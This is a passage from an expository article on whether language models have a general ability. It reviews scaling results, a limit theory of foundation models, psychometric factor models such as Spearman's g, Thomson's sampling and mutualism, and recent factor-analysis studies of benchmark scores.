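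Model size alone predicts particular abilities even less well. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) analysed the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 kinds of task from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language-model tests. Size accounted for 52% of the variation in scores on a task about humorous changes to names, but only 12% on a logic puzzle about who is telling the truth.

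A few numbers taken from a model's results on other tests predicted its scores much better than size did. For each of the 19 tasks, Kearns fitted several methods to the lowest-scoring 80% of models and used them to predict the scores of the rest. On a transformed scale, the average squared error was 3.6 using size alone. It fell to 1.5 with a standard method that summarises a model's scores on the other 18 tasks in five numbers, and to 1.2 with Kearns's own five-number method. Both methods predicted better than size on every task. The difference between the two five-number methods was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single task.

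This comparison favours the summaries because they use measured scores, while size is known before testing. Still, it shows that models' abilities vary together in ways that size doesn't capture.

### A theory of infinitely large models

Most scaling laws are curves fitted to measurements. Shu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models*, try to derive them by asking what happens as a model and its training grow without limit. They define a performance function $\mathcal{E}(N,P,K)$, where $N$ is the amount of data, $P$ the number of parameters and $K$ the number of training steps. Emergent intelligence, in their theory, is the behaviour that a model approaches as all three go to infinity. If this limit exists, the distance from it splits into three parts:

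$$\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{E}(N,P,K)-\mathcal{E}(\infty,\infty,\infty) =\;& [\mathcal{E}(N,P,K)-\mathcal{E}(N,P,\infty)]\\
&+[\mathcal{E}(N,P,\infty)-\mathcal{E}(N,\infty,\infty)]\\
&+[\mathcal{E}(N,\infty,\infty)-\mathcal{E}(\infty,\infty,\infty)].
\end{aligned}$$

The first bracket comes from stopping training early, the second from the model's limited size, and the third from limited data. Shu and colleagues derive an upper bound for each. The first bound shrinks exponentially with the number of training steps, while the other two shrink as power laws in model size and data, in line with the measured scaling laws.

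Whether the limit exists depends on the network's blocks, the similar groups of layers that developers stack to make a large model. A block's Lipschitz number, written $\operatorname{Lip}(T_i)$, is the most it can stretch the distance between two inputs. A block that doubles every number has a Lipschitz number of 2, for instance. The theory requires that

$$\operatorname{Lip}(T_i)\le 1 \ \text{ for all } i>K_0, \qquad \|T_i-T\|\le\epsilon_i \ \text{ with } \ \sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\epsilon_i<\infty.$$

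The first condition means that, beyond some depth $K_0$, no block moves any two inputs further apart. Without it, 100 blocks that each stretched a small difference by 10% could make it nearly 14,000 times larger. The second condition requires the blocks to approach a single fixed operation $T$ quickly enough that their differences from $T$ have a finite sum. Differences of $1/i^2$ at block $i$ would meet this condition because they add up to about 1.64, but differences of $1/i$ would not, because their sum grows without limit.

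Shu and colleagues also conclude that emergent intelligence occurs only when $\operatorname{Lip}(T)$ is exactly 1. This makes some intuitive sense, because if every block shrank differences by 10%, 100 blocks would reduce a difference to less than a thirty-thousandth of its original size, and the network's output would depend very little on its input. By their analysis, designs like that of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, have a suitable limit, but designs like that of its predecessor, GPT-1, do not.

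The theory still depends on a guarantee about parts. Its first condition concerns the stability of blocks rather than their skill, but it must hold for every block beyond a certain depth $K_0$ and for every pair of inputs. The condition is also hard to test on a real model, because $K_0$ could be greater than the model's depth.

We can't infer much about how capable the limiting system is from the fact that a limit exists. A stack of blocks that pass on their input unchanged appears to meet both conditions, since the blocks are identical and each has a Lipschitz number of 1, yet the stack can't do anything. The theory may help explain why very deep networks can be trained and why their loss falls in a regular way. It doesn't predict which abilities a model of a given size will have, or explain why the same model is good at so many different things.

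### How a general factor comes out of test scores

Psychologists have studied the same question in people for over a century. In 1904, Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and proposed that a single "general intelligence", or $g$, influenced all the scores. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) reports that the average correlation between varied mental tests is about 0.45 to 0.50 in people.

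A general factor is a number for each person that accounts for as much of these correlations as possible. In the simplest model, someone's score on test $j$, measured relative to the average, is

$$z_j = \lambda_j g + e_j.$$

The loading $\lambda_j$ gives the strength of the connection between the test and the factor, and $e_j$ is whatever affects only that test. If $g$ and all the scores are on a standard scale, two tests should have a correlation of

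$$r_{jk} = \lambda_j\lambda_k.$$

Suppose the first of three tests has a correlation of 0.72 with the second and 0.63 with the third, and the second and third have a correlation of 0.56. The first test's loading satisfies $\lambda_1^2 = 0.72\times0.63/0.56 = 0.81$, so it is 0.9, and the others are 0.8 and 0.7. The general factor then accounts for 81%, 64% and 49% of the variation in the three scores, or 65% on average.

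Any three positive correlations give an answer to this calculation, so getting one is not evidence for a single factor. With four tests, the single-factor model can fail, because $r_{12}r_{34}$, $r_{13}r_{24}$ and $r_{14}r_{23}$ should be equal if it holds. When one factor leaves too much unexplained, researchers add others.

Another common method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most from person to person. If $n$ tests all have the same positive correlation $r$ with each other, this sum accounts for $(1+(n-1)r)/n$ of the total variation. For five tests with correlations of 0.5, that is 60%, whereas the one-factor model above would give 50%. Percentages from different studies are therefore not directly comparable.

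A strong factor doesn't show that people have a single general ability that causes their scores. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) distinguishes psychometric $g$, a statistical summary of test scores, from psychological $g$, which would be a real capacity in the mind. Several theories accept psychometric $g$ but reject psychological $g$.

### Two accounts without a general ability

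The psychologist Godfrey Thomson suggested in 1916 that tests correlate because they draw on overlapping sets of small mental elements. Suppose there are 1,000 elements, whose levels vary independently from person to person, and each test adds up a random half of them. Two tests will share about 250 of their 500 elements, so their correlation will be about $250/500$, or 0.5. This is close to what psychologists find in people, though no element in the example is general.

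If test $j$ draws on a share $p_j$ of the elements, the expected correlation between two tests is

$$\frac{p_jp_k}{\sqrt{p_jp_k}} = \sqrt{p_j}\,\sqrt{p_k}.$$

This has the same form as the one-factor model, with $\sqrt{p_j}$ as the loading. Tests that use 81%, 64% and 49% of the elements would have correlations of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56, the same as in the earlier example. We therefore can't tell from the correlations whether the tests measure one general ability or many small ones. In Thomson's account, $g$ corresponds to a person's total over all the elements, and it predicts scores well even though no test uses it as a single ability.

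Benchmarks for language models could easily overlap in this way. A history test and a mathematics test both require a model to read the question, follow the instructions and give the answer in the right form.

Van der Maas and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, proposed instead that separate abilities help one another to grow. In their model, called mutualism, ability $x_i$ changes over time according to

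$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = a_i x_i\left(1-\frac{x_i}{K_i}\right) + a_i\sum_{j\ne i}\frac{M_{ij}\,x_j x_i}{K_i}.$$

Here $a_i$ sets how fast the ability grows, $K_i$ is the level it would reach alone, and $M_{ij}$ is how much ability $j$ helps it. When growth stops,

$$x_i = K_i + \sum_{j\ne i}M_{ij}x_j,$$

so each ability ends up above its own limit by an amount that depends on the others. For example, suppose two abilities would reach levels of 10 and 6 alone, and $M$ is 0.25 in both directions. Together, they reach about 12.3 and 9.1.

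This makes the final abilities correlate even if the limits $K_i$ are unrelated. With equally variable limits, two abilities that help each other with strength $M=0.25$ have a correlation of 0.47. With 16 abilities, $M=0.05$ between each pair produces a correlation of 0.51, because each ability receives small benefits from 15 others.

Something similar may happen during training. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark's networks learned a large task only when they were also trained on smaller ones. But the scores of finished models can't show whether their abilities helped one another develop, because overlapping tests would produce the same correlations.

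### Factor studies of language models

Researchers look for such factors in AI by treating models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the mental tests. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting ordinary text). The three factors fit the data poorly by the usual standards, as they expected with so few models, but a second statistical method grouped the tasks similarly.

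Ilić and Gignac found a strong general factor and a weaker one for reading and knowledge combined, rather than the separate factors they had expected for reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialised knowledge. Test scores had an average correlation of 0.73, well above the average for people, but nine of the twelve tests came from the same collection, MMLU, and none measured spatial ability. Ilić and Gignac also note that tests with many questions measure models very consistently, which raises the correlations. They call the factor "artificial general ability" and leave open whether it reflects intelligence or only acquired expertise.

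More recent studies have found different numbers of factors. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, identified eight, including long-document comprehension, social and ethical judgement, and graduate-level reasoning. Tasks that look alike often belonged to different factors, as did two tests of whether one sentence follows from another. A summarising task shared a factor with mathematics, perhaps because both require exactness. By contrast, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found a single general factor.

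| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors, together 82% of the variation |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | A general factor with 66%, plus a smaller one |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Eight factors |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | One general factor |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | One component with 90% |

Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of tests and method. Burnell and colleagues let their factors correlate, and comprehension and reasoning had a correlation of 0.51. Maimon and colleagues required uncorrelated factors, so anything common to all the tests had to go into one of their eight factors or be divided among them. The same scores also allow many equally good sets of factors, just as one can describe a location by its distance north and east or by its distance along two diagonal roads. The number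 of factors is therefore not a count of separate things inside the models.

A single score loses useful information. *SkillEval* (Arda and Zheng, 2026) estimated separate skills for 3,811 models from their answers to 9,523 questions. These estimates predicted the models' answers to new questions more accurately than their average scores did.

A factor also can't represent abilities that none of the tests measures. For example, a general factor from text benchmarks would have missed a weakness that Haznitrama and colleagues found in GPT-5. They gave models a search task in which they had to find tokens hidden in boxes without opening the same box needlessly. In one comparison, GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 when it saw only pictures of the boxes and 0.99 when it also had a description in words. People's scores didn't differ significantly between the word and picture versions of the task.

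### A factor across models and a faculty inside one

A factor analysis describes differences between models, so its results depend on which models the researchers compare. Expensive cars tend to be faster, quieter and more comfortable than cheap ones, so an analysis of many cars would find a strong general factor. That factor would exist because manufacturers have more money to spend on all three qualities when they build an expensive car, not because any one part of the car produces them all.

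Suppose a developer trains ten models, each with twice the computing budget of the one before. In all of them, language and arithmetic use separate attention heads. Both abilities improve from each model to the next, so the two scores correlate strongly across the ten models, and an analysis finds a general factor. But disabling the arithmetic heads in any one model would not affect its language ability.

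Size does explain part of the correlation in real data. Among Burnell and colleagues' models, the correlation with the logarithm of size was 0.70 for comprehension, 0.51 for reasoning and 0.49 for language modelling. A standard formula estimates what correlation would remain among models of the same size $s$:

$$r_{jk\cdot s} = \frac{r_{jk}-r_{js}r_{ks}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{js}^2)(1-r_{ks}^2)}}.$$

The correlation between comprehension and reasoning falls from 0.51 to 0.25, the one between comprehension and language modelling from 0.43 to 0.14, and the one between reasoning and language modelling from 0.22 to about zero. These estimates are rough because they come from only 29 models.

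Kearns made a similar adjustment with many more models. Removing the part of each score that model size predicts lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. In a conventional factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. In Kearns's own statistical model, which takes size into account, the largest factor accounted for 41%. Kearns concludes that the general factor is best explained as a stand-in for size.

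That conclusion goes too far, because Kearns's model also changes the scale of the scores to allow for their levelling off near zero and 100%. With this change but no information about size, the largest factor again accounted for 41%. So the change of scale, rather than size, seems to have broken up the dominant factor. The remaining correlation of 0.48 also means that size can't be the whole explanation.

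But the number of parameters is only one part of a training budget. One of two models of the same size may have trained on much more text, had better data, or had more practice at following instructions. Each of these advantages can raise many scores at once. In Ilić and Gignac's study, the correlation between the general factor and the number of parameters was 0.54, so size accounted for about 29% of the variation in the factor on a straight-line fit. These advantages may account for some of the rest.

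Time has a similar effect, because later models tend to be better at everything. Krakauer's 19 models range from Llama 2, released in July 2023, to reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, and their general scores rise with release date, which makes the figure of 90% hard to interpret. When the models are split into shorter periods and compared on four tests, the main component's share of the variation falls from 92% in 2023 and early 2024 to 64% after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. Krakauer interprets this as growing specialisation, but the 64% comes from only four models. Four models can differ in at most three independent ways, so the main component would account for at least a third of the variation even if the tests had nothing in common.

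None of this rules out a general faculty inside a model. Larger budgets might improve many abilities by improving a mechanism they all use, such as one that retrieves relevant information from earlier in the text. To show this, researchers would have to change the mechanism in a single model and see whether its scores on very different tasks rise or fall together.

The available evidence on how training changes models suggests that general ability is less unified. In Burnell and colleagues' data, models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at predicting ordinary text (−0.50). These correlations come from comparing different models, which may also differ in other ways. But if they reflect the effect of that training, one change can improve one broad ability and damage another, which would be surprising if a single faculty controlled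 both.
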